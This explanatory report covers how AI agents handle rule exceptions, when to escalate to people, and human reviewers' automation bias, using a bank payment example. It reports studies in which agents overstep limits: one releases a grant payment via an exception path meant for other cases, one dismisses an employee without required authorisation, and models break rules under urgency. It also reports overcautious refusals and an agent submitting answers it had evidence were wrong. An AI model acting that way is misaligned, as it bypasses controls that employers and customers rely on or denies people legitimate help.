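A run failed if the agent missed a single requirement, even a minor one, so agents could have followed most of the rules despite the figure of 13.8%. If a task had ten independent requirements and an agent met each of them 82% of the time, it would meet all ten in only about 14% of runs (0.82¹⁰ ≈ 0.14). A bank using such an agent would have a breach in most of its files.

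Another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, graded the requirements that simple software could not check. On 120 runs that an expert had also reviewed, the model and the expert agreed 88% of the time. The model passed ten runs that the expert failed and failed four that the expert passed, so it was more often too lenient than too strict. The researchers had used those runs to refine the model's instructions, so its accuracy on new runs may be lower.

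The expert reviewers were software engineers, not lawyers, and Yu and colleagues say that a failed run is not a legal finding. Some requirements came from companies' own procedures. For example, one insurance rule requires the agent to read a summary of the policy before checking whether the person reporting a claim has authority to do so. Agents broke that rule in 47 of the 466 runs that reached the right result by the wrong procedure.

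In one insurance run, GPT-5.4 mini requested a review of a possible total loss. It read the policy, prepared the request and corrected it, and the customer confirmed the final version. The result was right, but the agent never checked whether the person reporting the loss had authority to do so. Skipping such a check is especially risky with exceptions, because it may be the only step that would show the case is unusual.

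### Why the same models seem both rigid and careless

The first two experiments gave the model one rule and asked whether to apply it. In Yu and colleagues' tasks, the customer wanted a dispute filed or a bill corrected, and the rules appeared only in the background instructions. A model may follow a rule rigidly when asked about it directly, yet fail to apply it while handling a different question.

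An example in *Unfinished-Bench* (2026) shows that where a rule is stated can affect whether an agent follows it. An agent using Gemma 4 12B, a small Google model, had to pay out a research grant, but the payment had only one of the two signatures it needed. The procedure also contained an exception path, meant only for re-sending payments that a bank had returned. When the rules were in an internal document, the agent stopped twice. After a second automatic message to continue, it noted that the exception path was for returned payments, then used it to release the money. When the user stated the same rule directly, the agent still had not paid after six automatic messages. This is one run of one small model in each condition, but it illustrates a risk of writing exceptions into a procedure: an agent under pressure to finish may use an exception meant for a different case.

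*HANDBOOK.md* (2026) reports that agents often carry out a check that a rule requires and then act against the result. In one test, company policy forbade dismissing an employee without written authorisation from one of two named people. A vice-president who was neither of them ordered an immediate dismissal. The agent, which had read the restriction, searched for the authorisation, found none and went ahead with the dismissal. Forgetting the rule therefore cannot explain its decision.

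*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that urgency also led all 12 models tested to override regulatory rules. Some models followed the rules less closely when they knew the fine for breaking them, treating it as a cost of doing business.

An agent can refuse a reasonable request from a customer whose shirt arrived torn and obey an unreasonable one from somebody who sounds senior or hurried. Making the agent more flexible in general would help with the first problem but probably worsen the second. The agent needs to distinguish facts that bear on the rule's purpose, such as damage in the post, from circumstances that only make breaking the rule convenient.

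### The case for strict machines

Until agents can do that reliably, a regulated firm has good reasons to prefer strictness. DosSantos DiSorbo and colleagues accept that rigid rule-following may be better where exceptions have serious legal consequences or affect many other people. In their scenarios, the consequences fall mainly on the people directly involved. A bank that wrongly releases a payment to a sanctioned group may have helped to fund it, which is far more serious than a shop losing the price of a shirt because it wrongly accepted a torn one.

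The case for applying rules strictly is stronger for AI agents because they handle so many cases. A clerk who believes a sad story makes one exception, but an agent that accepts it will probably make the same exception every time, and customers can tell one another which story works. Strict treatment is also more predictable. Katz and Zamir found that models' decisions varied far less than people's, so two customers with the same facts are more likely to get the same answer from a model. That consistency is valuable when the rule is sound, but a flawed rule then causes the same mistake for every customer.

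One objection to strict agents is that they also enforce rules nobody could defend. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison et al., 2026) tested how models respond to requests for help getting round rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a justified exception. Models refused 75.4% of the requests. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule should not hold, but this did not stop them from declining. The test bears only indirectly on a bank's agent, because a user who wants help evading a rule is in a different position from an official who may waive it. Still, it suggests that recognising an exception and acting on it are separate abilities.

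That separation could be useful to a bank, because the agent handling the charity's payment could point out that a reported licence might change the answer while still keeping the payment blocked. *HANDBOOK.md* recommends enforcing critical limits in ordinary software outside the model. A bank could do this with software that prevents release until a member of staff has recorded a valid licence, so that the agent could question the rule but not break it.

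Sometimes the better remedy is to rewrite the rule. *PolicyBank* (2026) lists ambiguous wording as a cause of overly conservative behaviour by agents, and traces some of their failures to gaps in the policy. A company that wants to accept shirts that arrive torn can add a sentence saying so. This works for exceptions that somebody has already seen but, as Hart argued about all rules, it cannot cover those that nobody has thought of.

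### Differences between models, and newer ones

An agent's strictness also depends on which model a firm buys. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* found that compliance varied by 46 percentage points across 12 models under identical conditions. Vanderbilt Law School's *The AI's Philosophy of Contract* describes a test in which models advised whether to break a contract. On the same facts, GPT-5 always recommended breaking it, Gemini Pro did so 71.3% of the time and Claude Opus 4.1 only 3.9%. All the models correctly identified when breaking the contract would be profitable, so the difference probably lay in how they weighed keeping a promise against making a profit. A firm that switches models may therefore change how it handles exceptions without anyone deciding to.

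No published study appears to have repeated the exception experiment on models released in late 2026. Yu and colleagues did use OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, but only to grade other models' work. *Conduct Under Pressure* (2026), which compared 60 models, found that newer ones held their position against a pushy user more often than older ones. That firmness would help an agent resist a customer's invented story, but it could also make the agent harder to persuade when the story is true.

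## How a system decides to pass a case to a person

An agent that cannot tell whether a customer's story is true can escalate the case to someone who can check. GPT-5 escalated often in the GAIN benchmark, but each needless escalation takes up a reviewer's time. A common approach is for the agent to act when it is confident enough and escalate otherwise.

### The threshold for escalating

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate*, work out how sure an agent should be. Their rule uses two costs: c_e, the cost of escalating a case, which is mostly staff time, and c_w, the larger cost of a wrong action. A correct action costs nothing. If p is the probability that the agent's decision is right, acting on it costs (1 − p)c_w on average, while escalating always costs c_e. Escalating is therefore cheaper when c_e < (1 − p)c_w, which rearranges to:

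p < 1 − c_e/c_w

Suppose a bank pays £40 to have someone review a stopped payment, and loses £800 in compensation and business when it wrongly refuses one. An agent should then refuse a payment without review only if it is more than 95% sure that refusing is right (1 − 40/800). At 90%, refusing would lose the bank £80 on average, which is more than the review costs, so the agent should escalate. At 98%, the average loss is £16, so it should refuse.

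This calculation assumes that the reviewer is always right. If reviewers make mistakes in a share q of cases, the expected cost of escalating a case is c_e + q·c_w, and the threshold falls to 1 − q − c_e/c_w. With c_e/c_w = 0.05, a bank whose reviewers are wrong 3% of the time should let the agent act when it is at least 92% likely to be right.

The rule also needs the agent to be calibrated, so that decisions it makes with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time. An agent that overstates its confidence by five percentage points will act on payments where its real chance of being right is 90%, losing an average of £80 on each when a review would have cost £40. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that costs rise with the size of the bias, whether the agent is overconfident or underconfident. Shaikh (2026) reaches a similar result in *Knowing When to Ask for Help* for agents that can hand over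 a task partway through. The excess cost depends on calibration, and the most serious failures are confident but wrong predictions.

### Where eight models draw the line

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predicting whether a hotel guest would cancel, whether a lender had approved a loan, whether readers had labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer had preferred. Each case came with a statement of how accurate a simple prediction would be, for instance that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. The model made its prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

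A model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which it escalates half the time. Turning the formula round gives the cost of a mistake, as a multiple of the cost of escalating, at which that threshold would be correct:

| Model | Implicit threshold | Cost multiple that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
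| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Above 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Above 100% | None |

Nobody had told the models what a mistake would cost. Most of these thresholds would suit some organisation, but none would suit the bank, where a mistake costs 20 times as much as a review. Six of the models would act too readily there, and the other two would escalate most cases even if their predictions were certain to be right. The figures are approximate because the researchers fitted a straight line to uneven results.

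Model size did not reliably predict caution. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A bank that upgrades to a larger model in the same family therefore needs to measure the threshold again.

The researchers then left out the accuracy statement and inferred the level of accuracy implied by each model's escalation rate. The implied accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while the models' average accuracy was between 75% and 80%. The models were overconfident in 66% of the 304 combinations of model and type of case.

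An average can hide large errors in a model's estimates of its own accuracy. GPT-5-mini's estimates averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but they were 38 points too low on one group of loans and 27 points too high on one group of Wikipedia comments. A lender that checked only the average would think the model was well calibrated. The loan test also counted a prediction as right if it matched the lender's decision, even if that decision was a bad one.

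### Teaching a model the rule

An organisation can simply tell the model what mistakes cost. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told two models that a wrong action cost four times as much as escalating, which makes the correct threshold 75%. They also tried allowing the models to reason for longer. These are the shares of cases in which each model made the cheaper choice between acting and escalating:

| Condition | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
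|---|---|---|
| No help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Qwen needed both changes to improve much. Reasoning alone made its predictions more accurate but also made it escalate less often, so it acted on too many weak predictions. GPT-5-mini improved with either change alone, perhaps because it still does some reasoning at OpenAI's lowest reasoning setting.

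The most effective method was to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that took the accuracy from the statement, calculated the expected cost of a mistake and compared it with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in almost every test, at cost ratios from 2 to 50 and even on film preferences, which had not been part of its training.

When the researchers removed the accuracy statement, the score fell to about 84%. Training had taught the model to use a probability but not to estimate one, so it did the arithmetic correctly on an accuracy figure it had made up, usually between 75% and 85%. At the cost ratio of four, where a small error in that figure changes the decision, its score fell to between 48% and 68%.

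A regulated firm would therefore have to supply the probability, most likely from the outcomes of past cases. This may work for common cases, but exceptions are rare, and the firm may never learn how a refused case would have turned out.

### Ten thousand payments with the same record

A system whose probabilities are perfectly accurate can still miss every exception. Suppose the bank stops 10,000 payments with identical records, each showing a match with a sanctions list and no licence on file. The bank is right to refuse 9,800 of them. Valid licences cover the other 200, but the bank has no copies.

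The agent is 98% confident in every refusal and right 98% of the time, so it is perfectly calibrated. Because 98% is above the 95% threshold, it escalates none of the 10,000 payments and refuses them all, including the 200 exceptions it should have allowed.

Refusing every payment in the group is also the cheapest policy, based on the record alone. Each refusal has an expected cost of 0.02 × £800 = £16, while a review costs £40. Across the whole group, refusals cost the bank £160,000, compared with £400,000 if staff reviewed every case. As with the ten stopped payments described earlier, a more capable model would do no better with the same record.

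Changing the costs does not help the agent find the cases it would be wrong to refuse. If the bank decided that a wrong refusal cost more than £2,000, the expected loss from refusing would exceed £40 and the agent would escalate all 10,000 cases. Because the records are identical, the agent can only send every case to staff or none. The bank may also have set the £800 too low, since it covers the bank's own losses and not those of a clinic that runs out of medicine because a charity's payment never arrived.

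Training the system to recognise which cases staff handle better leaves the same gap. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) describes a "rejector", a component that learns whether to send each case to a person or leave it to the model. People may do better because they have information that privacy rules keep from the model. A rejector can use this advantage if the advantage is concentrated in a recognisable type of case, but it would treat the 10,000 identical payments alike.

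Past decisions can also mislead a rejector, because the data omit the phone calls that justified some of them. In *Confounding-Robust Deferral Policy Learning*, Gao and Yin (2023) propose sensitivity analysis as a partial remedy, which tests how much conclusions would change if hidden factors had influenced the decisions. This can make a system more cautious about what it has learned, but it cannot recover what was said in the calls.

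Information from outside the record would help. If a perfect check identifies an exception, the bank spends £40 on a review and avoids an £800 mistake, saving £760. Since 2% of the payments are exceptions, it would be worth paying up to 0.02 × £760 = £15.20 a case for the check. A check that found only half the exceptions, with no false alarms, would be worth up to £7.60 a case.

### Asking for the missing fact

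Asking the customer or a colleague a question can take much less effort than a full review. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) shows that it can also produce a better decision than handing over the case. In the paper's example, two yes-or-no facts determine which of four answers is correct. The system has one fact and the expert has the other, so each can narrow the choice to two answers and be right half the time. Passing the case between them cannot raise accuracy above 50%. If the system asks for the expert's fact and combines it with its own, it is right every time.

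Something similar could happen with the charity's payment. An agent with a copy of the licence can read which projects it covers, while the relationship manager knows which project the money is for. Deciding the case requires both facts. But the example overstates the advantage of asking, because a bank reviewer can usually open the same file as the agent.

Pugnana and colleagues also prove that a system limited to a certain number of questions should ask them where the expected reduction in its errors is largest. But the system has to estimate that reduction from the record, which gives it no basis for choosing among the 10,000 payments. The bank would do better with a question it could easily put to every customer.

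Suppose an automatic request for a licence costs £2. All 200 customers with valid licences reply, and so do 1,000 others whose documents are irrelevant or out of date. The requests cost £20,000 and staff reviews of the 1,200 replies cost £48,000. The total of £68,000 is less than half the £160,000 the bank loses by refusing everyone, provided the reviewers catch the bad documents.

Banks have begun to build agents that ask questions of this kind. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent from the British bank NatWest that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments before sending them to a specialist team. On historical cases, it increased classification accuracy by 30.6%. The developers work for the bank. Their evaluation used a synthetic agent, and distressed customers might give less useful answers. The result concerns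 sending a case to the right team, which is easier than deciding whether a rule should apply.

### Whether agents notice that something is missing

The bank can tell its agent to ask for a licence because it already knows that licences go missing from files. In less familiar cases, the agent has to detect that information is missing. *HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026), from the AI data company Scale AI, measured this skill with 300 tasks in software engineering and database queries. The researchers took tasks that leading models could solve and created three to five gaps in each by removing details or making the instructions ambiguous or contradictory.

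In one task from Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, the agent has to count "quick pit stops" in motor races, but nothing in the database defines "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, a language model that supplies the missing detail if the question addresses one of the gaps and otherwise replies only "irrelevant question". Every agent is told in its instructions that this help is available and when to use it.

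Most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could explore the data, but only 11% when it had just the task description. A system that decides whether to escalate before opening the case file would miss most gaps of this kind.

The main score, Ask-F1, combines precision (P), the share of questions that address a real gap, with recall (R), the share of gaps the agent asks about. Its formula, 2PR/(P + R), stops an agent from scoring well by asking about everything. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall but 8% precision, and scores 14.5%.

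With every detail supplied, the four models in the main experiment solved between 75% and 89% of tasks within three attempts. When they had to ask for the missing details, they solved between 4% and 24%. The researchers later tested other models, including GPT-5.5:

| Model | Tasks solved | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 4% | 56% | 18% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9% | 53% | 25% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 20% | 39% | 48% |
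| Claude Opus 4.6 | 24% | 40% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29% | 53% | 53% |

The share of tasks solved is a harsh measure, because an agent had to resolve every gap in a task to pass. Recall measures missed gaps more directly, and the agents missed about half of them or more. The two older GPT models mostly carried on with a wrong assumption, while Claude sometimes submitted an answer despite clear evidence that it was wrong. To escalate such cases, Claude would need to act on its doubt as well as sense it.

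Newer models have overtaken these results. In October 2026, Scale Labs ranked Muse Wonder 1.0 first with 79.67, followed by MuseSpark 1.3 with 66.89 and GPT-6 Astra with 65.32. These scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved within three attempts, as they were in the earlier ranking. The best models can therefore find and resolve most of the gaps in this test.

Part of the improvement may come from training aimed at this skill. *HiL-Bench* (Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes training Qwen3 32B with a reward for each useful question, a penalty for irrelevant or repeated ones, and a further reward for the share of gaps it found. The model's Ask-F1 score rose by 28 percentage points on database tasks and 17 on software tasks. Training on one kind of task also improved results on the other, which suggests that the model learned something general about asking. Each test used only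 30 tasks.

Instructions can help too, but their effect depends on the software around the model. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial programming agents. Telling OpenAI's Codex that it must ask, and would fail otherwise, raised the share of tasks it solved from 7% to 53%. With Anthropic's Claude Code, the best set of instructions raised the share only from 3% to 15%. Claude Code responded more to a rule against inferring missing details from existing code.

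These tests are easier than the bank's problem. Every HiL-Bench task has at least three gaps, so an agent that assumes something is missing will always be right, whereas that assumption would be wrong for 98% of the bank's payments. A careful agent can also notice the benchmark's gaps, for example when it looks for a definition of "quick" and finds none. A missing licence in a file is a similar hint, but nothing in the file would lead the agent to ask what the supervisor said in a meeting.

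### Escalating whole categories

A firm can also require escalation for certain types of case, however confident the agent is. For example, staff might review every stopped payment to a relief charity, or every insurance claim that involves a death. Category rules are easy to explain to an inspector, and they still work when the agent is overconfident.

Rules that send a whole category of cases to staff work only if the record shows the category. Suppose the bank's files identified relief charities, which accounted for 500 of the 10,000 payments and 100 of the 200 exceptions. Refusal would be right for only 80% of the charity payments, well below the threshold. Sending all 500 to staff would cost £20,000, and wrongly refusing the 100 exceptions among the other payments would cost £80,000. The total would fall from £160,000 to £100,000.

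A calibrated agent that had the exception rate for charities would escalate the same 500 cases without a special rule. The rule is useful when the agent doesn't have that rate, or when the firm suspects that wrong refusals in the category do more harm than estimated. But the rule doesn't help identify the 100 exceptions outside the category.

Sarkar (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Autonomy in Regulated Agentic AI*, proposes building category rules into both the training and supervision of a financial compliance agent. Each training task has a label saying whether the agent should escalate it, and the agent receives a reward for matching the label. Separate software forces an escalation if, for example, an answer cites no regulation. Under the proposal, requests for legal opinions, guarantees and predictions of the regulator's behaviour go to a person.

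Sarkar generated the escalation labels from templates, without a compliance professional, so a high score would mean agreement with those templates. The trials were also tiny. In one with 12 tasks, a weak agent made none of the required escalations without the supervising software and 67% with it. Before any extra training, a language model made 100% of the required escalations in one trial and 50% in another on the same eight tasks. By design, a quarter of the tasks should have needed escalation, so the difference was probably a single task. Sarkar presents this instability as the main finding.

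The supervising software never intervened in the trials with the language model, because the model cited a regulation in every answer. A rule that escalates any answer lacking a citation is easy to enforce, but an agent can satisfy it and still answer a question that it should have passed to a person.

### Flags from staff and customers

The person with the missing information can sometimes start the escalation. A relationship manager who learns that the bank has stopped a charity's payment could flag the case and attach a note about the telephone call. The charity could also flag it and send its licence. Unlike the agent's own doubts, a flag can add a fact that isn't in the record.

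Some evidence from customer service suggests that staff should be able to step in without waiting for the system. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment at Alibaba in August 2024 with 647 workers and 680,676 chats. Workers supervised an AI agent that handled some standard enquiries, while also handling their own chats. Software passed a chat to the worker when the agent could not solve the problem or the customer became frustrated, and workers could also take over on their own judgement.

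Workers maintained the quality of service when the software handed over a technical problem, but did less well when it handed over a frustrated customer. By then the conversation was harder to rescue, and workers sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Workers who stepped in on their own initiative, before the customer became frustrated, limited the decline in quality more.

Alibaba randomly chose which workers supervised the agent, but not which chats they took over. Workers may have picked easier chats, which would make early intervention look more effective than it was. The experiment still shows a weakness of waiting for signs of trouble before involving a person, since a complaint may reach staff only after the harm has occurred.

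People also can't flag a problem they don't know about. A charity that receives no explanation for a delayed payment may not realise that the bank does not have the charity's licence. Large customers with lawyers will probably object more often than small ones, and people with no valid case can object too. A flag should therefore trigger a check of the facts rather than automatically release the payment. A bank that relies on flags alone will miss exceptions among customers who do not complain.

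### Random audits

A random audit can reach those customers because it doesn't rely on anyone's suspicion to select cases. If the agent is wrong in 2% of cases, the probability that a sample of n cases contains no error is 0.98ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 149, so a sample of 149 cases has a 95% chance of including at least one error, and would include about three on average.

At £40 each, 149 reviews would cost £5,960. They would correct only about three of the 200 wrong refusals, so the audit is worthwhile mainly for what the bank learns. Finding even one valid licence could lead it to start asking every customer for theirs. If the error were rarer, at a rate of 0.2%, the bank would have to audit 1,497 cases for the same 95% chance.

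These figures assume that the auditor recognises an error in the sample. An auditor who reads only the agent's record will find a sanctions match, no licence and a refusal that follows the rule, and will mark the case as correct. To find the mistake, the auditor has to ask the customer for the licence.

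## What the person who receives the case can grasp in time

A reviewer who receives the case of the charity's payment starts much like the auditor, with only the agent's record and a summary of why the rule requires a refusal. To do better than the agent, she has to notice that something may be missing and have time to look for it.

### Noticing, understanding and projecting

The engineer Mica Endsley described what such a person needs as situational awareness. Her 1988 definition, which National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) quotes, has three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean, and projecting what will happen next. MITRE (2021) gives the example of a pilot, who must know the state of the aircraft, the weather around it and how the two are related. Applied to the charity's payment, the levels are:

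- **Noticing:** the payment matches a list entry, the file has no licence in force, and the relationship manager has had a call from the charity.
- **Understanding:** an empty licence field means that the bank has no copy, which is not the same as the charity having no licence.
- **Projecting:** if the bank refuses, a clinic may run out of medicine. If it releases the money and the licence has lapsed, the bank may have broken the law.

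Endsley also listed the ways each level fails, and *Situation awareness errors in anesthesia and critical care in 200 cases* reproduces her list. People fail to notice something when the data are unavailable, as with an unlogged telephone call, or hard to detect, as when the call is logged on page 30 of a file that the agent has condensed into one paragraph.

People misunderstand a situation when they have the wrong mental model or rely too much on default values. When a summary describes the payment as "unlicensed", it presents a gap in the file as a fact about the charity. The reviewer has to question that description before she thinks to ask for the licence. If she had worked on the case from the start, she would know which databases she had searched and what she had not yet asked, but she receives only the result of a search she did not see.

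Projection can fail when people extend current trends too far. If refusal was right in the last 49 cases like this one, the reviewer will expect it to be right again. That expectation is reasonable, but it gives her no reason to find out what would happen to the clinic if she were wrong.

### Watching a system that is usually right

The problem is worse for staff who only monitor an agent and step in when it fails. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist writing about automated industrial processes, observed that automation leaves people to check that the system is working and, if it isn't, to take over or call someone more experienced. An operator who spends the day watching gets little practice at the practical skills needed to take over or the thinking needed to diagnose the fault.

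Human Factors 101's *The Ironies of Automation* (2020) quotes Bainbridge's best-known point, that removing the easy parts of a job can make the difficult parts harder. A compliance officer who handles 50 ordinary payments a day learns what ordinary payments look like. If an agent handles those and passes her only the strange ones, she has less to compare them with. Bainbridge also concluded, as quoted in *Ironies of automation* (2020), that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators, because people rarely have to intervene.

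In *Situation awareness and the future of automation*, Endsley calls a similar problem the automation conundrum. As automation becomes more reliable, the people overseeing it become less likely to be aware of critical information and able to take over.

Some of this loss may begin with where people look. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment by Troya and colleagues on doctors examining the bowel with software that marks suspected polyps. The doctors' eyes travelled a shorter distance when the software was on. The doctors may have been waiting for it to mark something, though shorter eye movements could also mean they were looking more efficiently.

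According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey used "complacency" for relying on an automated system and "bias" for adopting its advice without checking it. They explained both by the way people divide limited attention, and found that people are especially likely to skip checks when they have a lot to think about. A bank that doubles a reviewer's caseload should therefore expect her to check less of each case.

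### Professionals who follow wrong advice

Training in AI use does not remove automation bias. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All had completed a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that the group given flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group given error-free advice scored 84.9%.

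Bias may not explain all of that gap. The second group had good advice on all six cases and the first on only three, so a physician in the first group who rejected every planted error and worked those cases alone might still have scored lower. To isolate the harm, researchers need to know what each physician would have answered without help.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 physicians in dermatology 16 questions each. The physicians answered each question unaided, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

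Most of the harm occurred when the model's wrong answers looked well supported. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 23 of 25 cases if none of the sources seemed to support the model, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. These numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the citations at random, so the questions in the second group may have been harder.

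The result is still a warning for banks. In a medical quiz, a source that seems to support a wrong answer has usually been misread or badly chosen. In the charity's case, the agent can cite the rule, the list entry and the empty licence field, and all three do support a refusal. A reviewer who checks every citation will find them accurate and may still make the wrong decision.

Experts in other settings have been harder to sway. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes a test in which pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. The advice moved the expert's estimate across a 25% threshold in only 67 of 560 assessments, correcting 29 judgements and spoiling 38. Under time pressure, the share of spoiled judgements stayed at about 7%, but the errors appeared to be larger. That 7% is a share of all assessments, including those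 where the advice was good, so the risk when a correct expert receives wrong advice must be higher.

Doctors in routine practice may also copy AI suggestions less than experiments suggest. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial that compared the clinical notes of doctors who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A program trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance, and diagnoses, tests and treatment plans did not differ significantly. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but the comparison could not show whether a doctor had accepted one bad suggestion in an otherwise ordinary note.

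### When a person and an AI do better together

If reviewers sometimes make a correct recommendation worse, a firm needs to know when adding one helps. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It compared performance using Hedges' g, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.23).

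Much depended on which one that was. If people were better than the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46). If the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI's alone (g = −0.54). One experiment in the collection used the same set-up for different tasks, with these rates of correct answers:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
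| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. They found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer, so a bank cannot assume that the agent's explanations will help its reviewers. However, the results varied widely between experiments, nearly all of which predate current language-model assistants.

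Later trials with language models fit the same pattern. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* summarises a 2024 trial with 50 physicians, in which those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%. The model alone scored 16 percentage points more than the physicians without it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, used the same cases with a version of GPT-4 set up to compare its reasoning with the clinician's. Clinicians scored 75% without it and 82% to 85% with it. The model alone scored 87%, which was not significantly different from the scores of clinicians who used it.

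Clinicians in these trials could not question the patient or order another test, because each case came as a written description of the history, examination and test results. They therefore lacked the human reviewer's main advantage. A bank reviewer who only rereads the file is in the same position, and the agent may well be better at that task. If she telephones the charity, she can learn something the agent doesn't know, and she then compares much more favourably with it.

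### How many minutes each case gets

Whether she telephones depends largely on her workload. Three reviewers who each work 150 hours a month have 54 minutes for each case if the agent escalates 500 cases a month, but only 13.5 minutes if it escalates 2,000. A small change in the agent's threshold for escalating could cause such an increase while the number of reviewers stays the same.

The clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues averaged 631 to 688 seconds per case, or about 11 minutes, although the case description gave them everything they needed. Diagnosing a patient is only roughly comparable to screening a payment, but if a payment took as long to read and consider, a reviewer with 13.5 minutes would have two or three left to find out what the file omits. She could leave a message for the relationship manager, but probably not confirm a licence with the authority that issued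 it.

Even these averages are optimistic, because they are calculated as if cases arrived evenly and reviewers did nothing else. But a reviewer who can set a case aside for two days needs only a few minutes to send a question and a few more to read the answer. If her employer expects her to close each case before she opens the next, she cannot wait for the answer.

Faster reviews may cost the bank more than they save. Suppose the £40 review in the earlier example takes 54 minutes. At the same hourly rate, a 13.5-minute review costs £10, saving £30. A wrong refusal costs the bank £800, so the saving disappears if hurrying causes extra wrong refusals in 3.75% of cases (30/800), or 75 of the 2,000 cases each month.

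The bank would need 12 reviewers to give all 2,000 cases 54 minutes each. Its three reviewers could instead divide their time unevenly. If they spent six minutes on each of 1,500 cases, they would have 36 minutes for each of the other 500. They could do this only if they could tell from the first page of a case which length of review it needed.

### What a usable hand-off contains

A usable hand-off gives the reviewer the facts she needs to continue the enquiry. For the charity's payment, it might look like this:

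| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule applied | The bank blocks any payment that matches a sanctions entry unless it has a licence in force on file. |
| Evidence | The recipient's name matches a list entry. The licence field is empty. |
| What is missing | Nobody has asked the charity for a licence. The telephone log shows a call on Monday, with no note of what was said. |
| Whom to call | The relationship manager who took the call, the charity's finance officer, and the authority's licensing desk, with their numbers. |
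| Deadline | The supplier will cancel the order for medicine if the money has not arrived by Friday. |
| What can still be reversed | The bank can release a blocked payment later. It may not be able to recover one that it has released. |

The rule and the evidence help the reviewer notice what matters. The list of missing facts helps her understand that the file is incomplete, and the deadline and the options for reversal help her predict the result of each choice. With all of this information, she can plan to keep the payment blocked today, call the relationship manager now, and decide before Friday.

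An agent will probably find the missing facts the hardest part to write, since agents often overlook gaps. The bank can help by making some questions compulsory. For every stopped payment, it could require the agent to state whether anyone has asked the customer for a licence, when, and what the customer replied.

The names and telephone numbers also lead the reviewer to people with knowledge that the hand-off itself does not need to contain. For example, a colleague who would never put an opinion of a director or a supervisor in writing may share it with a reviewer over the phone.

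Bainbridge's point that operators must always know which tasks the computer is handling also applies here. If the agent has already sent the charity a standard refusal letter, the reviewer needs to know before she calls. She also needs to distinguish what the agent read from what it concluded. If the agent read "no licence on file" and concluded "unlicensed", the hand-off should label "unlicensed" as an inference.

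### Judging before seeing the answer

The bank could hide the agent's recommendation until the reviewer has written down her own. Everett and colleagues tested a version of this by randomly assigning clinicians to see the model's opinion either before or after forming their own. Those who saw it first scored 85% overall, compared with 82% for those who judged first, a difference that could easily be chance. But clinicians who saw the model's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps.

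This is weak evidence against judging first, because the model was usually right and seeing good advice early should help. Judging first is meant to protect people from bad advice, but it does so only partly. The dermatology physicians and pathology experts all judged first, and some still gave up correct answers. But their first answers let the researchers count how often this happened, and a bank could do the same by recording its reviewers' first judgements.

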